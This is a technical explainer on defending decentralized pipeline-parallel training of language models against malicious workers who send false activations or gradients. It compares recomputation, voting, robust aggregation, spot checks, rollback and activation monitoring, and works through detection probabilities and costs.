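# Verifying pipeline-parallel training: recomputation, gradient aggregation and activation monitoring compared

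## How does pipeline-parallel training work, and how can one dishonest worker spoil it?

Pipeline-parallel training is a way to train neural networks that are too large for one machine. It splits the network's layers into consecutive groups and places each group on a different machine, which passes its output to the next. Engineers developed the method for data centres, where one owner controls all the hardware. Researchers have since adapted it to machines that belong to different people and communicate over the internet, hoping that groups without a data centre can train large models by pooling their machines.

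When strangers pool hardware to train a model, a participant may return false results because the machine is faulty, because its owner wants the reward without doing the work, or because the owner wants the run to fail. The other participants then use those results in their own computations. One defence is to repeat the work and compare the results. Another is to combine the participants' proposed updates by a rule that gives outliers little weight, and a third is to monitor the statistics of what the machines pass to each other. Which of these helps depends on what the machines send and to whom.

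A neural network is a chain of layers, and each layer is a function with adjustable numbers called parameters or weights. Training repeats the same step thousands of times. The forward pass runs a batch of text through the layers to produce predictions and measures their error as a single number, the loss. The backward pass then goes through the layers in reverse to compute the gradient, which is the rate at which the loss changes with each parameter. An optimizer uses the gradient to adjust each parameter slightly in the direction that lowers the loss.

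### Dividing the data and dividing the model

The simplest way to spread this work is data parallelism. Every machine, or worker, holds a complete copy of the model and computes a gradient on a different share of the batch. The workers then average their gradients in an exchange called an all-reduce and apply the same update, so their copies stay identical. But each worker needs enough memory for the whole model, and the all-reduce transfers a lot of data. *SWARM Parallelism* (Ryabinin, Dettmers and colleagues, 2023) gives a figure of 2 gigabytes per synchronization for a model with one billion parameters and 16-bit gradients.

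Pipeline parallelism divides the model instead. Each worker holds one stage, which is a group of consecutive layers, and needs only enough memory for that stage. Splitting each batch into micro-batches keeps the stages busier, because stage 1 can start on the second micro-batch while stage 2 processes the first. Some stages still sit idle at the beginning and end of each batch.

Pipeline-parallel training can work over slow connections because computation grows faster than communication as the model gets larger, which Ryabinin and colleagues call the square-cube law. If a stage multiplies n × n matrices, its computation grows as n³, while the output it sends grows as n². Doubling the model's width therefore requires eight times the computation but only four times the traffic, so the graphics processors (GPUs) spend a smaller share of their time waiting for the network. In their test at 500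 megabits per second, with no added delay, the GPUs were busy 18% of the time with layers the size of those in BERT-base, a small language model, and 82% of the time with layers the size of GPT-3's.

Large decentralized runs split both the model and the data. *DiLoCo-SWARM* (Senghaas, 2025) describes the result as a grid, with the parts of the model along one side and the shares of the data along the other. A grid of 16 stages with 8 replicas each has 128 workers. The replicas of a stage are workers that hold the same weights and process different text. A pipeline is a chain of 16 workers, one per stage. In *SENTINEL*, Dolatabadi, Ajanthan and colleagues (2026) at Pluralis Research used this grid for most of their experiments, simulating the workers on a few GPU servers. Their model follows the design of Meta's Llama-3 but has only 0.6 billion parameters in 16 layers, so each stage is a single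 layer.

### One batch, forward and back

A batch in this run consists of 96 passages of 1,024 tokens (words or pieces of words), 12 passages for each pipeline. In the third pipeline, say, the worker at stage 1 turns its passages into 1,024 numbers per token, applies its layer and sends the result to stage 2. This output is an activation, and it holds about 12.6 million numbers. Stage 2 applies its own layer and sends a new activation to stage 3, and so on up to stage 16, which predicts the next tokens and computes the loss. With θ_s for the weights of stage s and h_s for its activation:

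$$h_s = f_s(h_{s-1};\,\theta_s)$$

Then the direction reverses. Stage 16 works out how the loss would change with each number that it received from stage 15, and sends that array back. The array is an activation gradient, and it is as large as the activation itself. A stage in the middle uses the incoming activation gradient twice. By the chain rule of calculus it computes the activation gradient for the stage before it, g_s, and it computes a parameter gradient, p_s, which is the change it proposes to its own weights:

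$$g_s = \left(\frac{\partial f_s}{\partial h_{s-1}}\right)^{\!\top} g_{s+1}, \qquad p_s = \left(\frac{\partial f_s}{\partial \theta_s}\right)^{\!\top} g_{s+1}$$

The worker at stage 5 passes g₅ back to stage 4. It averages p₅ with the parameter gradients of the other seven replicas of stage 5, and all eight then make the same change to their weights.

Within each pipeline, activations go to the next stage and activation gradients go to the previous one. Parameter gradients go to the replicas of the same stage in the other pipelines. If each pipeline sends its share in one piece, a training step involves 240 transfers between stages (15 boundaries, two directions, eight pipelines). The eight workers at each of the 16 stages then average their parameter gradients.

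### SWARM: pipelines without fixed members

A rigid grid works badly on volunteers' machines because each pipeline runs at the speed of its slowest member, and if one worker drops out, the other 15 wait. SWARM, built by Ryabinin and colleagues, instead assembles a temporary pipeline for every micro-batch. A trainer process, which needs no GPU and holds no weights, carries the micro-batch from stage to stage. At each step it looks up which workers serve the next stage, picks one, sends it the activation and waits for the result. After the last stage, it goes back through the stages in reverse order. A worker that is twice as fast gets twice as many micro-batches. If a worker does not respond, the trainer uses another one at the same stage, which has identical weights, so training can continue as long as every stage has one live worker.

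The same team used the system to train a one-billion-parameter language model for about four weeks on 400 cheap cloud GPUs that the provider could withdraw at any moment. The learning curve was similar to that of conventional training.

All of this protects a run against failures but not against false answers. In the published routing procedure, a trainer temporarily bans a worker after an error or a timeout, but does not check the content of its answers. Under the speed rule, trainers would even send more micro-batches to a worker that returns zeros without computing anything, because it answers sooner than an honest one.

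In the original SWARM system, each worker runs its own trainer process. Dolatabadi and colleagues instead have the run's coordinator operate the trainers centrally. Every activation and activation gradient already passes through a trainer, so a trusted trainer can also inspect them. A trusted node that does this is called a verifier. They present this as a simple extension of SWARM, and the software change is simple, but it puts a central party back into a decentralized system, and the method's security depends on that party. They leave volunteer-run trainers to future work.

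### What the attacker may do

In *SENTINEL*'s threat model, malicious workers can sit at any of the middle stages and replace the activations or activation gradients they are supposed to send with anything they like. The first and last stages are assumed to be honest because they handle the training text and compute the loss. In the experiments, the last two layers are honest, which leaves 13 of the 16 stages open to malicious workers. All traffic between stages passes through trusted verifiers. Fewer than half of the replicas at each stage are malicious, which means at most three out of eight. The defender aims to identify the malicious workers and exclude them.

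Lu, Dai and colleagues (2024) used a similar threat model in *Position* two years earlier. They too trusted the first and last stages and allowed any stage between them to be malicious. They assumed the attacker knows the whole framework and most details of the training. But they considered only a single pipeline, so there were no replicas to compare.

The threat model in *SENTINEL* leaves out the all-reduce. It doesn't cover a worker that sends correct activations and activation gradients but submits a false parameter gradient to its fellow replicas; *SENTINEL* leaves that case to robust aggregation. It also excludes attacks that aim to do something other than disrupt training, such as backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that an attacker plants in the model.

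The limit of "fewer than half" is hard to guarantee in an open run. The standard experiments fix the number of malicious workers at two of the eight at each open stage, or 26 in the whole grid. In an open run, nobody knows who is malicious, and chance determines which stages they join. If each worker at the 13 open stages had an independent one-in-four chance of being malicious, the probability that at least one stage had four or more malicious workers, enough to break the limit, would be about 79%. At one in ten, it would still be about 6%. With only eight replicas per stage, the assumption therefore needs a pool with a much smaller share of malicious participants than in the experiments.

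### What the attacks do when nobody checks

The attacks take little skill. In a constant attack, the worker skips its computation and sends an array of zeros or ones. In a random-value attack, it sends random numbers from a standard normal distribution. A scaling attack multiplies the correct array by some factor. The experiments used −1, which reverses every sign. A random-sign attack flips each sign with a set probability. "Bias addition", despite its name, adds random noise to the correct array. "Invisible noise" replaces the array with random numbers whose mean and spread follow those of the correct one. It is modelled on an older attack against data-parallel training. A delay attack sends an array from an earlier step.

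Dolatabadi and colleagues trained their 0.6-billion-parameter model for 5,000 steps on C4, a large collection of web text. All workers were honest for the first 1,000 steps, and then the malicious ones attacked, six at a time. The table shows the final validation loss (the average error on text kept out of training, where lower is better) for the runs without verification.

| What the malicious workers send | In place of activations | In place of activation gradients |
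|---|---|---|
| Nothing false (clean run) | 3.82 | 3.82 |
| Zeros | 11.76 | 3.94 |
| Ones | 7.78 | 10.63 |
| Random values | 7.78 | 9.60 |
| All signs reversed | 4.11 | 3.89 |
| Signs flipped with 10% probability | 4.62 | 3.99 |
| Correct values plus noise | 3.89 | 10.81 |
| Invisible noise (99% setting) | 7.68 | 4.18 |
| Values from 100 steps earlier | 7.68 | 10.16 |

Loss is measured on a logarithmic scale, so the differences are larger than they look. A loss of 3.82 corresponds to an even choice among about 46 next tokens, a loss of 7.68 to one among about 2,200, and a loss of 10.16 to one among about 26,000. The loss of 11.76 in the first attack is the natural logarithm of 128,000, roughly the size of Llama-3's vocabulary, so that model does no better than one that gives every token the same probability. These are single runs, so a gap of one or two hundredths means little, but most of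 the gaps are far wider.

The same false array can be ruinous in the forward pass and almost harmless in the backward pass. If a worker sends zeros instead of activations, the later stages receive no information about the text being processed. Sending zeros instead of activation gradients deprives the earlier stages of gradients from that share of the batch, but they still receive gradients from the other pipelines.

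The paper gives two reasons why attacks on activations do more harm than attacks on activation gradients. Activations are orders of magnitude larger, which leaves room for larger distortions, and a false activation reaches more of the network. But the paper's figures support this for only half of the attacks in the table. Ones, random values, added noise and old values all did more harm when applied to activation gradients. The difference in size may explain some of that, since an array of ones swamps the true gradients, which are tiny. It cannot easily explain the result for old gradients, which should be about the right size.

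One dishonest worker can corrupt the gradients of its whole pipeline. Suppose eight pipelines of 16 stages each train in parallel, and the worker at stage 8 of the third pipeline sends a false activation. Stages 9 to 16 of that pipeline then compute on false input, and the loss comes out wrong. The activation gradients sent back are computed from that loss, so they are wrong at every stage down to the first. All 16 workers in the pipeline therefore contribute a contaminated parameter gradient to the average for their stage, where it has a weight of one eighth. If the same worker had sent a correct activation but a false activation gradient, only stages 1 to 7 would have been affected.

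In plain data parallelism with 128 workers, each worker supplies 1/128 of the average. In the grid, one worker can spoil an eighth of the average at every stage, and six workers in different pipelines, fewer than 5% of the total, can spoil six of the eight pipelines. Once all 26 malicious workers are active, almost no pipelines are clean. If two of the eight workers at each of 13 stages are malicious, and their positions within the stage are random, the probability that a given pipeline contains no malicious workers is 0.75¹³, or about 2%.

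### Why honest workers look guilty

Later workers cannot stop the damage because they cannot recognize it. In an example from Lu and colleagues, a stage receives an array of zeros. It has nothing to compare the array with, so it must rely on the stage before it, and it processes the zeros and passes on the result. Replicas are of limited help because the eight workers at a stage have the same weights but process different text, so their activations differ even when all eight are honest.

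The honest worker at stage 9 applied its layer correctly, but to a false input, so its output differs from those of the other seven replicas of stage 9. The same happens at every later stage up to 16. An outside observer who looks for unusual outputs one stage at a time will therefore find one malicious worker and eight honest ones, and can't tell from the outputs which is malicious. Dolatabadi and colleagues call this the cascading effect. A false activation gradient spreads in the same way, but back towards stage 1.

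The effect can also hide which worker is dishonest. A small distortion may grow from layer to layer and become noticeable only several stages later, at an honest worker. *SENTINEL* therefore places verifiers at every boundary between stages and has them notify one another when a micro-batch is already suspect.

SWARM's random routing lets one malicious worker do more damage than it could in a fixed grid, where the worst reported outcome is that every worker in one pipeline is falsely accused. In SWARM, an undetected malicious worker serves many trainers in turn and distorts the running averages that each trainer uses to judge new signals. The honest workers at an entire stage can then look abnormal.

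### Correct and normal are different things

The honest worker at stage 9 did its job but looks as if it had not. Checking whether a worker behaved can mean checking its output for correctness or for normality. The output is correct if it is what the layer's function yields, given the input that arrived and the stage's current weights. It is normal if it resembles what the stage usually produces.

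Whether an output is correct and whether it looks normal are separate questions. The output at stage 9 is correct but abnormal, as is the output of an honest worker whose share of the text happens to be strange. An activation from 100 steps earlier may look normal on its own, since the same stage produced it from real text, but it is incorrect because it comes from different text and older weights. In the unverified run, such activations raised the loss to 7.68.

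Recomputation tests whether a worker's output is correct, so the checker needs the worker's input, the stage's weights and enough computing power to run the stage again. Robust aggregation and activation monitoring test whether the signals look normal, which requires little more than the signals themselves and some idea of what is usual.

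## What does repeating every computation guarantee, and at what price?

Duplication, in which a second worker repeats all of a worker's computation, can trace an error to its source without a description of normal activations. If the worker at stage 8 sends a false activation, the honest worker at stage 9 produces an abnormal output. A second worker that applies the same layer to the same false input gets the same output, which clears the worker at stage 9. But an honest worker that repeats the computation at stage 8 gets a different result from the one sent, which shows that the error began there.

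Suppose two workers hold the weights of stage 8. A trusted node, such as a SWARM trainer run by the coordinator, sends both of them the activation from stage 7, and each applies the layer and returns its output. If the outputs match, the node forwards one of them to stage 9. If they differ, it raises an alarm and holds the batch back. In the backward pass, both workers receive the same activation gradient and return the one they compute for stage 7. They can also return their parameter gradients for comparison, which would cover the false contributions to the all-reduce that Dolatabadi and colleagues leave to robust aggregation. The intermediate node must be trusted because if stage 7 sent its output directly, a malicious worker there could send each copy a different array, and two honest workers would return different outputs.

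### Two copies detect an error, three can vote

A mismatch between two copies proves that at least one is wrong, but not which one. With a third copy, the node can identify the wrong one by majority vote, as long as at most one of the three is malicious. Running r copies of every computation leaves 1/r of the useful throughput. For example, eight replicas of a stage grouped into pairs process four shares of the batch instead of eight. This loss occurs on every step, whether or not anyone attacks.

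*DRACO* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2018) proves that, in data-parallel training with a central server, recovering the exact gradient despite any s malicious workers takes at least 2s + 1 copies of each computation, however the workers encode their answers. With exact recovery, the trained model is identical to one trained without attackers. The same count applies to a vote at a pipeline stage. If three of the eight replicas may be malicious, seven must repeat the same work. The one left over isn't enough for a second vote, so the whole stage processes one share of the batch at a time.

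Detecting a fault takes less redundancy than correcting it, because a single honest copy is enough to produce a mismatch. *Randomized Reactive Redundancy for Byzantine Fault-Tolerance in Parallelized Learning* (2019) describes a deterministic scheme in which the coordinator runs only enough redundancy to detect faults, then adds more after a fault to correct the result and identify the faulty workers. A pipeline could likewise run each computation on two workers and bring in a third after a mismatch, but it would still lose half its throughput when no fault occurs.

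### Making each stage check the one before

Lu and colleagues applied recomputation to a single pipeline without replicas. They first tested two attacks, with only one stage malicious at a time. In the forward attack, the malicious stage reverses the sign of every number in its activation, and in the backward attack it sends random numbers in place of the activation gradient. They fine-tuned existing language models with 350 million to 7 billion parameters, splitting each across six machines, and measured perplexity, the exponential of the loss (a loss of 3.82 is a perplexity of about 46).

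Lu and colleagues ran the attacks on two of the models with three collections of text. When the attacker interfered in 70% of training iterations, perplexity rose in all twelve tests, by factors between 1.8 and 87. The paper's text gives a factor of more than 200, but its table does not support this. At 30%, seven of the twelve attacked models ended with a *lower* perplexity than the clean ones. Lu and colleagues suspect that the clean models had overfitted, meaning they had trained so long that they fitted their training text too closely. If so, the clean runs are also a poor baseline for evaluating the defence.

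In the defence, each worker holds a copy of the previous stage's layers next to its own. Stage 4, for example, receives the output of stage 3 together with the input that stage 3 reports having used. It runs the copied layers on that input and checks that the result equals the output. This check alone leaves a loophole, since a malicious worker at stage 3 could invent an input, compute honestly on it and send a matching pair. Stage 2 therefore also sends its output straight to stage 4, over what Lu and colleagues call a jumping connection. With ĥ₂ for the reported input, stage 4 checks two conditions:

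$$\hat{h}_2 = h_2 \qquad\text{and}\qquad f_3(\hat{h}_2;\,\theta_3) = h_3$$

If either fails, stage 4 raises an alert, which has three possible causes: stage 3 sent a false pair, stage 2 sent different arrays to its two recipients, or stage 4 raised a false alarm. A trusted central server that relays all the traffic rules out the second cause, because both recipients get the same array. The server can't distinguish between the other two, so for that iteration it bypasses stages 3 and 4 and sends stage 2's output directly to stage 5.

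During a bypass, stages 3 and 4 do not update their layers. Neither does stage 2, because the bypassed stage 3 holds a copy of its layers and the two copies must stay identical. In a six-stage pipeline, one alert therefore stops half the model from learning for that iteration, and a malicious worker can trigger this at will by raising false alerts.

The table shows perplexity under the forward attack, with and without the defence. The attack occurred in half of the iterations, according to the earlier version of the work, *Exploring the Robustness of Decentralized Training for Large Language Models* (Lu, Dai and colleagues, 2023).

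| Model | Scientific abstracts: clean / attacked / defended | Web text: clean / attacked / defended |
|---|---|---|
| OPT-350M | 22.6 / 601.9 / 19.3 | 41.4 / 3,563.6 / 34.9 |
| Bloom-560M | 67.2 / 1,682.9 / 22.5 | 122.3 / 3,984.8 / 61.7 |
| GPT2-1.5B | 35.3 / 185.1 / 19.1 | 53.4 / 2,435.2 / 36.6 |
| Bloom-7B | 59.1 / 818.4 / 27.9 | 102.9 / 3,077.2 / 52.6 |

The defence clearly rescued these runs, but all eight defended models also beat the clean ones, which a security measure should not do by itself. Lu and colleagues suggest that skipping layers reduced overfitting. According to the 2023 version, they had switched off dropout, a standard remedy for overfitting that randomly disables parts of a network, so that the copies would match the originals. A clean run with dropout would have shown how the defence affects model quality, but they report none.

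The advertised detection rate of 100% rests on a logical argument and was not tested separately. The argument holds for a single malicious stage but fails when two neighbouring stages cooperate. Suppose the workers at stages 3 and 4 do so. Stage 3 sends the same false activation to everyone. Stage 4, the only stage that checks it, does not report it and computes honestly on the false input. Stage 5 checks that stage 4's output matches its input and that this input is what stage 3 sent. Both checks pass, so the false activation goes undetected. In a grid where a quarter of the workers at each of 13 open stages are malicious, about 48% of pipelines would contain at least one pair of malicious neighbours.

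Dolatabadi and colleagues describe this defence as full duplication and say it uses half of the resources. Half is a fair description for computation, because almost every layer runs twice, even though no worker is dedicated to checking. With six stages, five are duplicated, so five of the eleven blocks of computation (45%) serve verification. With 16 stages, the share is 48%.

It leaves out memory and traffic. Each worker must hold the weights of two stages. If workers have barely enough memory for one stage, the stages would have to be half as large, so the pipeline would need nearly twice as many workers. Each activation also makes three trips instead of one, first to the server and then from there to each of the next two stages. Lu and colleagues describe the backward check only as mirroring the forward one. Taken literally, that would require each worker to hold a copy of the following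 stage too.

### DETOX: voting first, then robust aggregation

The other work that Dolatabadi and colleagues cite as full duplication, *DETOX* (Rajput, Wang and colleagues, 2019), is a different kind of scheme. Exact recovery with s malicious workers requires 2s + 1 copies of every gradient, so even five malicious workers would require eleven copies. To avoid this, *DETOX* uses fewer copies, accepts that some false results will win the vote among copies, and limits the damage with robust aggregation.

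The setting is data parallelism with a trusted central server, which owns the data and hands it out. The server randomly assigns the workers to groups of r and gives every member of a group the same data, so honest members return the same parameter gradient. For each group, it keeps the gradient that a majority returned, or zero if there is no majority. It then averages these results in small clusters and combines the cluster averages by a robust rule, such as the coordinate-wise median, which takes the middle value for each parameter separately.

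In the experiments, 5 of 45 workers were malicious and r was 3, which makes 15 groups. A false gradient can win only in a group with at least two malicious members, and the expected number of such groups is

$$\frac{45}{3}\cdot\frac{\binom{5}{3}+\binom{5}{2}\binom{40}{1}}{\binom{45}{3}} \approx 0.43$$

Voting thus reduces the malicious share from 11% of the workers to about 3% of the votes. In the test attack, malicious workers shifted their gradients by an amount small enough to pass as ordinary variation. Under this attack, an image classifier (ResNet-18, on the CIFAR-10 images) reached 43.7% accuracy with the median alone and 86.2% with voting followed by the median. On a harder set of images, the accuracies were 8.6% and 59.5%.

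A single iteration ran up to three times faster, even though each worker computed three times as many gradients. The server had been the bottleneck, because several robust aggregation rules take time that grows with the square of the number of inputs, and voting reduced the gradients it had to combine from 45 to 15. A pipeline stage with eight replicas has few gradients to combine, so voting would save little time there.

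The theory promises less when many workers are malicious. For groups of five or more and a malicious share ε, Rajput and colleagues prove that the expected number of false votes among q malicious workers is at most

$$\frac{2q}{r}\,\bigl(40\,\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)\bigr)^{(r-1)/2}$$

This falls exponentially as r grows, but the theorem requires ε to be below 1/40. At ε = 1/4 the bracket equals 7.5, so the formula's value rises with every added copy. Direct counting for a large pool gives lower rates. If a quarter of the workers are malicious and cooperate, false results win 15.6% of votes among three copies, 10.4% among five and 7.1% among seven. Seven copies therefore cut throughput to a seventh and still leave robust aggregation to handle a 7.1% share of false results, more than a quarter of the original 25%. DETOX filters out false results but does not provide the guaranteed detection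 that Dolatabadi and colleagues attribute to full duplication.

The simplest way to apply the scheme to pipelines would be to treat each whole pipeline as one worker, give three pipelines the same text and vote on their parameter gradients at the end. Most of these votes would have no honest majority, because at the share of malicious workers used in *SENTINEL*, only about 2% of pipelines contain none.

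Voting would therefore have to take place at every boundary between stages, in both directions. A grid of 16 stages would need 30 consecutive votes for each share of the batch. If two of the eight replicas at each open stage are malicious, a random trio contains both with a probability of 6/56, or 10.7%. An activation then has about a 23% chance of passing all 13 open stages without a malicious majority, which is about ten times the chance without voting but still low.

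The second half of DETOX, robust aggregation, would not remove a false activation that wins its group's vote. Robust aggregation works on parameter gradients because all replicas estimate the same quantity. The winning activations in different groups come from different texts, so their median is not an activation of any text. The false activation would therefore pass to the later stages, which would compute on it.

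### When the copies cooperate

All these schemes need copies that fail independently. If a quarter of the workers are malicious and cooperate, a randomly chosen pair is wholly malicious with probability ¼ × ¼, or 1 time in 16. Such a pair can agree on any false output it likes, and the comparison passes. For a pool of K workers with q malicious, *Detection and Mitigation of Byzantine Attacks in Distributed Training* (2022) gives the exact share of wholly malicious groups of r as

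$$\binom{q}{r}\Big/\binom{K}{r}$$

With 26 malicious workers among the 104 at the open stages, both workers are malicious in 6.1% of pairs. A batch has to pass 13 open stages, so the probability that it meets at least one such pair is about 57%. If every stage has exactly two malicious workers among eight and pairs form within the stage, each malicious worker has only one possible accomplice among its seven colleagues. The probability then drops to 1 in 28 for a single pair and 38% for the whole path.

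Colluding workers can still cheat if new pairs are drawn at every step, because a malicious worker can behave honestly with an honest partner and cheat only when paired with an accomplice. Keeping the pairings secret doesn't prevent this, because partners receive the same input and cooperating workers can identify their partners by comparing inputs. One owner may also run many workers under different names, in which case they need no secret channel to coordinate.

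Adding a third copy of each computation makes an undetected lie less likely, but the majority vote can be wrong. If a quarter of workers are malicious, all three workers in a group are malicious 1 time in 64, and only then does a lie go undetected. In another 9 of 64 groups, two malicious workers outvote an honest one, who is then wrongly blamed.

*ByzShield* (Konstantinidis and Ramamoorthy, 2020) points out that DETOX's guarantee depends on malicious workers landing in random groups, and attackers who can choose their positions can capture more groups than they would by chance. By the worst-case formula in *Detection and Mitigation of Byzantine Attacks in Distributed Training*, the five attackers from the DETOX experiment could capture two of the 15 groups, or 13% of the votes, though they make up only 11% of the workers. If a quarter of the workers were malicious, they could capture 37.5%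 of the votes. ByzShield assigns tasks so that any two workers have few in common, which makes it hard for a small coalition to hold a majority on many tasks. In numerical comparisons, this reduced the share of corrupted gradients by 36% on average.

If a trusted machine computes one of the two copies, the machines in a pair can never both be malicious. When their answers differ, the untrusted machine is at fault. But the coordinator would need as much trusted computing power as the volunteers contribute to useful training, and with that much hardware it could train the model without them.

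### When honest copies disagree

Comparison also requires two honest workers to produce the same output, which ordinary GPU arithmetic does not ensure. Computers store most numbers in floating-point format, which has a fixed number of significant digits, and round after each operation. The result of a sum can therefore depend on the order of the additions. In 32-bit arithmetic, (100,000,000 + 1) − 100,000,000 gives 0 because the format has too few digits to store 100,000,001. Subtracting the large numbers first gives the correct answer, 1.

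Each number in an activation comes from summing hundreds or thousands of products, which a GPU splits among many small processors and then combines. The split depends on the chip, the software library and sometimes the batch size. Two honest workers with different GPUs will therefore usually get results that differ in the last digits, and those differences carry into every later operation. A test for exact equality would wrongly flag both workers' results as incorrect.

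The schemes above mostly avoid the problem. Rajput and colleagues ran DETOX on cloud machines of a single type. Konstantinidis and Ramamoorthy made sure that all honest workers in their implementation returned exactly the same gradient. Lu and colleagues used four types of GPU but defined both of their checks as equality, with no stated tolerance, so it is unclear how their detector would treat rounding differences between honest workers.

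One solution is bitwise-reproducible arithmetic. All workers use operators that fix the order of every addition, the number format at each step and the method for computing functions such as exponentials. Any random choices, including dropout, must come from a shared seed. Honest workers then get identical bits on any supported hardware, so a single differing bit proves that one of them deviated. Workers can also compare short fingerprints of their outputs instead of the full arrays of 12.6 million numbers. The drawbacks are lower speed and less choice of hardware. The fastest GPU routines are fast partly because they order operations to suit a particular chip, and that chip's specialised matrix units may round differently from those of another generation. Reproducible operators must forgo some of these advantages, which is a serious loss in a network of volunteers' assorted machines.

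The alternative is a tolerance threshold: the node accepts two outputs h and h′ if their relative difference is small enough,

$$\frac{\lVert h-h'\rVert}{\lVert h\rVert} \le \tau$$

If the comparison accepts differences up to a threshold, workers can keep their fast routines, but a match no longer proves that the output is correct. The threshold must exceed the largest difference that rounding can produce between honest workers, and an attacker can alter the output by up to that threshold at every step. How large it must be depends heavily on the number format, since each stage rounds many times. A single rounding changes a 32-bit number by at most about 0.000006%, but it can change a number in bfloat16, a 16-bit format common in training, by up to 0.4%.

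Even a loose threshold would catch crude attacks. Reversing the signs of a random 1% of an activation's numbers produces a relative difference of about 20%, far above any plausible rounding error. When Dolatabadi and colleagues ran this attack without verification, it raised the final loss from 3.82 to 4.67. A loose threshold matters when an attacker knows τ and makes thousands of smaller changes, each below τ, in the same harmful direction.

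Tolerance also complicates voting. Unlike exact equality, a threshold can allow A to match B and B to match C while A and C are too far apart, which makes it unclear which copies form the majority. Konstantinidis and Ramamoorthy suggest grouping near-equal answers into clusters and voting among the clusters, but someone still has to decide how wide a cluster may be.

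## Can recomputing only part of the work be enough?

Duplication costs half the throughput even in a run where nobody cheats. A spot check is cheaper because a trusted machine repeats only a random sample of the work. At each step, the coordinator recomputes a given worker's output with probability q and compares the result with what the worker sent. A worker that corrupts k steps escapes every check with probability (1 − q)^k, so the coordinator catches it with probability

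$$1-(1-q)^k$$

At q = 5%, this probability is 40% after 10 corrupted steps, 64% after 20 and 95% after 60. On average, the first check fails at the 20th corrupted step. Only corrupted steps count, so a worker that cheats on one step in ten is caught after about 200 steps on average. The coordinator needs trusted machines with a twentieth of the volunteers' computing power, or about five machines for the 104 workers at the open stages of the *SENTINEL* grid.

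The formula holds only if workers can't predict which work will be checked. The coordinator can ensure this by saving every input and output and drawing the sample afterwards. The checking machine also needs the weights the worker had at that step. If the replicas synchronize after every step, one trusted replica at each stage can supply these weights.

Volunteers could also do the checking. If a quarter of them are accomplices who approve anything, the effective checking rate falls from 5% to 3.75%, and the chance of detection after 60 corrupted steps falls from 95% to 90%. The bigger difficulty is that a volunteer's accusation may be false, so somebody has to decide whether it is true.

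Random sampling is safer than checking the steps that look most suspicious, because it gives an attacker no way to influence which steps are checked. In Proof-of-Learning, a 2021 method that targets suspicious steps, the trainer saves checkpoints and a verifier recomputes the stretches in which the weights changed most, because honest steps usually change them only slightly. A cheat can therefore avoid checks by keeping the changes small. *Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, 2025), a paper on settling disputes between computing providers, cites practical attacks that others have demonstrated on such methods.

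### How much harm comes before the first failed check

Dolatabadi and colleagues briefly dismiss random sampling, arguing that some attacks damage training within a few steps. They support this with loss curves from their unverified runs, but report no runs that used random sampling.

The arithmetic partly supports them. With six simultaneous attackers and q = 5%, the coordinator needs about 48 steps on average to catch all six, and until then they can contaminate most of the pipelines. The optimizer in these runs, AdamW, changes each weight by roughly the learning rate at every step, whatever the gradient's size. At the learning rate of 0.0006, 20 steps in a consistently wrong direction move a weight by about 0.012, which is large given that the starting weights of such models typically have a spread of around 0.02.

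But their monitor is not always faster than spot checks, so slow detection can't be the whole objection. In the tests on C4, the monitor took about 6.5 steps on average to ban workers that sent zeros or random values instead of activations, but 71 steps when workers flipped 30% of the signs. It caught none of the workers that reversed or randomly flipped the signs of activation gradients. A 5% spot check takes 20 steps on average in every case, because recomputation exposes any false output, whatever its statistics.

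Recomputing a larger share of the work would catch the crude attacks as quickly as the monitor does. Dolatabadi and colleagues recommend keeping at least one trusted worker at every stage so that training can continue if volunteers leave. In a grid with eight replicas per stage, these trusted workers could stop training and only check the others. Each would recompute one in seven of the other workers' outputs at its stage and catch a worker that cheats at every step after seven steps on average. This would reduce throughput by an eighth.

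The monitor still has an advantage in those first few steps. It examines every signal, and when one looks wrong, it replaces that batch's gradients immediately, before it bans anyone. With a spot check, every false output that isn't sampled stays in the training run. At q = 5%, an attacker gets an average of 19 false outputs past the coordinator before one is caught. The 26 attackers in the standard experiments would together get about 500 past it.

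### Going back to a saved state

The coordinator can undo this damage if it has saved a checkpoint from earlier in the run. The checkpoint must include the weights and the two running averages that AdamW keeps for each weight, because false gradients contaminate those too. In 32-bit format, the weights and averages take 12 bytes per parameter, or about 48 gigabytes for the four-billion-parameter model, the largest in the *SENTINEL* experiments. The checkpoint must also record the position in the training text and the state of any random number generators. Trusted replicas can save all this locally, so a checkpoint every 100 steps adds little overhead.

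Saving every step takes far more space. *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang) estimates that the weights alone of the 405-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 take 810 gigabytes per step, so 100 steps need 81 terabytes. The paper calls this modest next to the storage of a large data centre, but few groups of volunteers own comparable storage.

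Knowing how far back to go is harder. A failed check proves that one output was false, but the same worker may have sent earlier false outputs that nobody sampled. If it cheated at every step, there is a 99% chance that it began within the last 90 steps. If it cheated on one step in ten, the coordinator has to go back about 920 steps for the same confidence.

With a log of everything passed between stages, the coordinator could recheck the worker's past outputs and find the first false one. In the *SENTINEL* grid, the 240 transfers in one step total about 6 gigabytes in 16-bit format, so a log of 100 steps takes 600 gigabytes.

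All workers, including the honest ones, must then repeat the lost steps, because the all-reduce has spread the false contribution to every replica and the changed weights have affected every later batch. If the coordinator saves a checkpoint every 100 steps and has a complete log, the network repeats about 70 steps per rollback on average: 50 from the last clean checkpoint to the start of the cheating, and 20 from then until its discovery. If the 26 attackers cheat one after another, the network repeats about 1,800 steps in a run of 5,000. Without the log, and with a safety margin of 90 steps, it repeats about 3,600.

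Rollback therefore works well against a limited number of attackers, but poorly if a banned participant can return under a new name, because each new identity forces everyone else to repeat work. It also doesn't undo a short attack that no check samples. A worker that corrupts five steps and then behaves honestly has a 77% chance of escaping detection. It is unclear how much lasting harm five corrupted steps do, because the attackers in the unverified runs did not stop, so the final losses don't show how well a model recovers.

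### Verde: a referee that recomputes one operation

When one volunteer accuses another of cheating, or two copies of a computation disagree, a referee without much computing power can find out who is right through a method called refereed delegation. A client gives the same program to several providers and accepts the answer if they all agree. If their answers differ, there must be a first operation at which the providers had the same inputs but got different outputs, and the referee needs to recompute only that operation.

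In earlier protocols for ordinary programs, the referee found this operation by halving the disputed stretch in each round. Arun and colleagues, mostly at the company Gensyn, adapted this method to neural networks in Verde. Their protocol cuts the stretch into more than two pieces at a time because the providers exchange only hashes, short fingerprints of the data.

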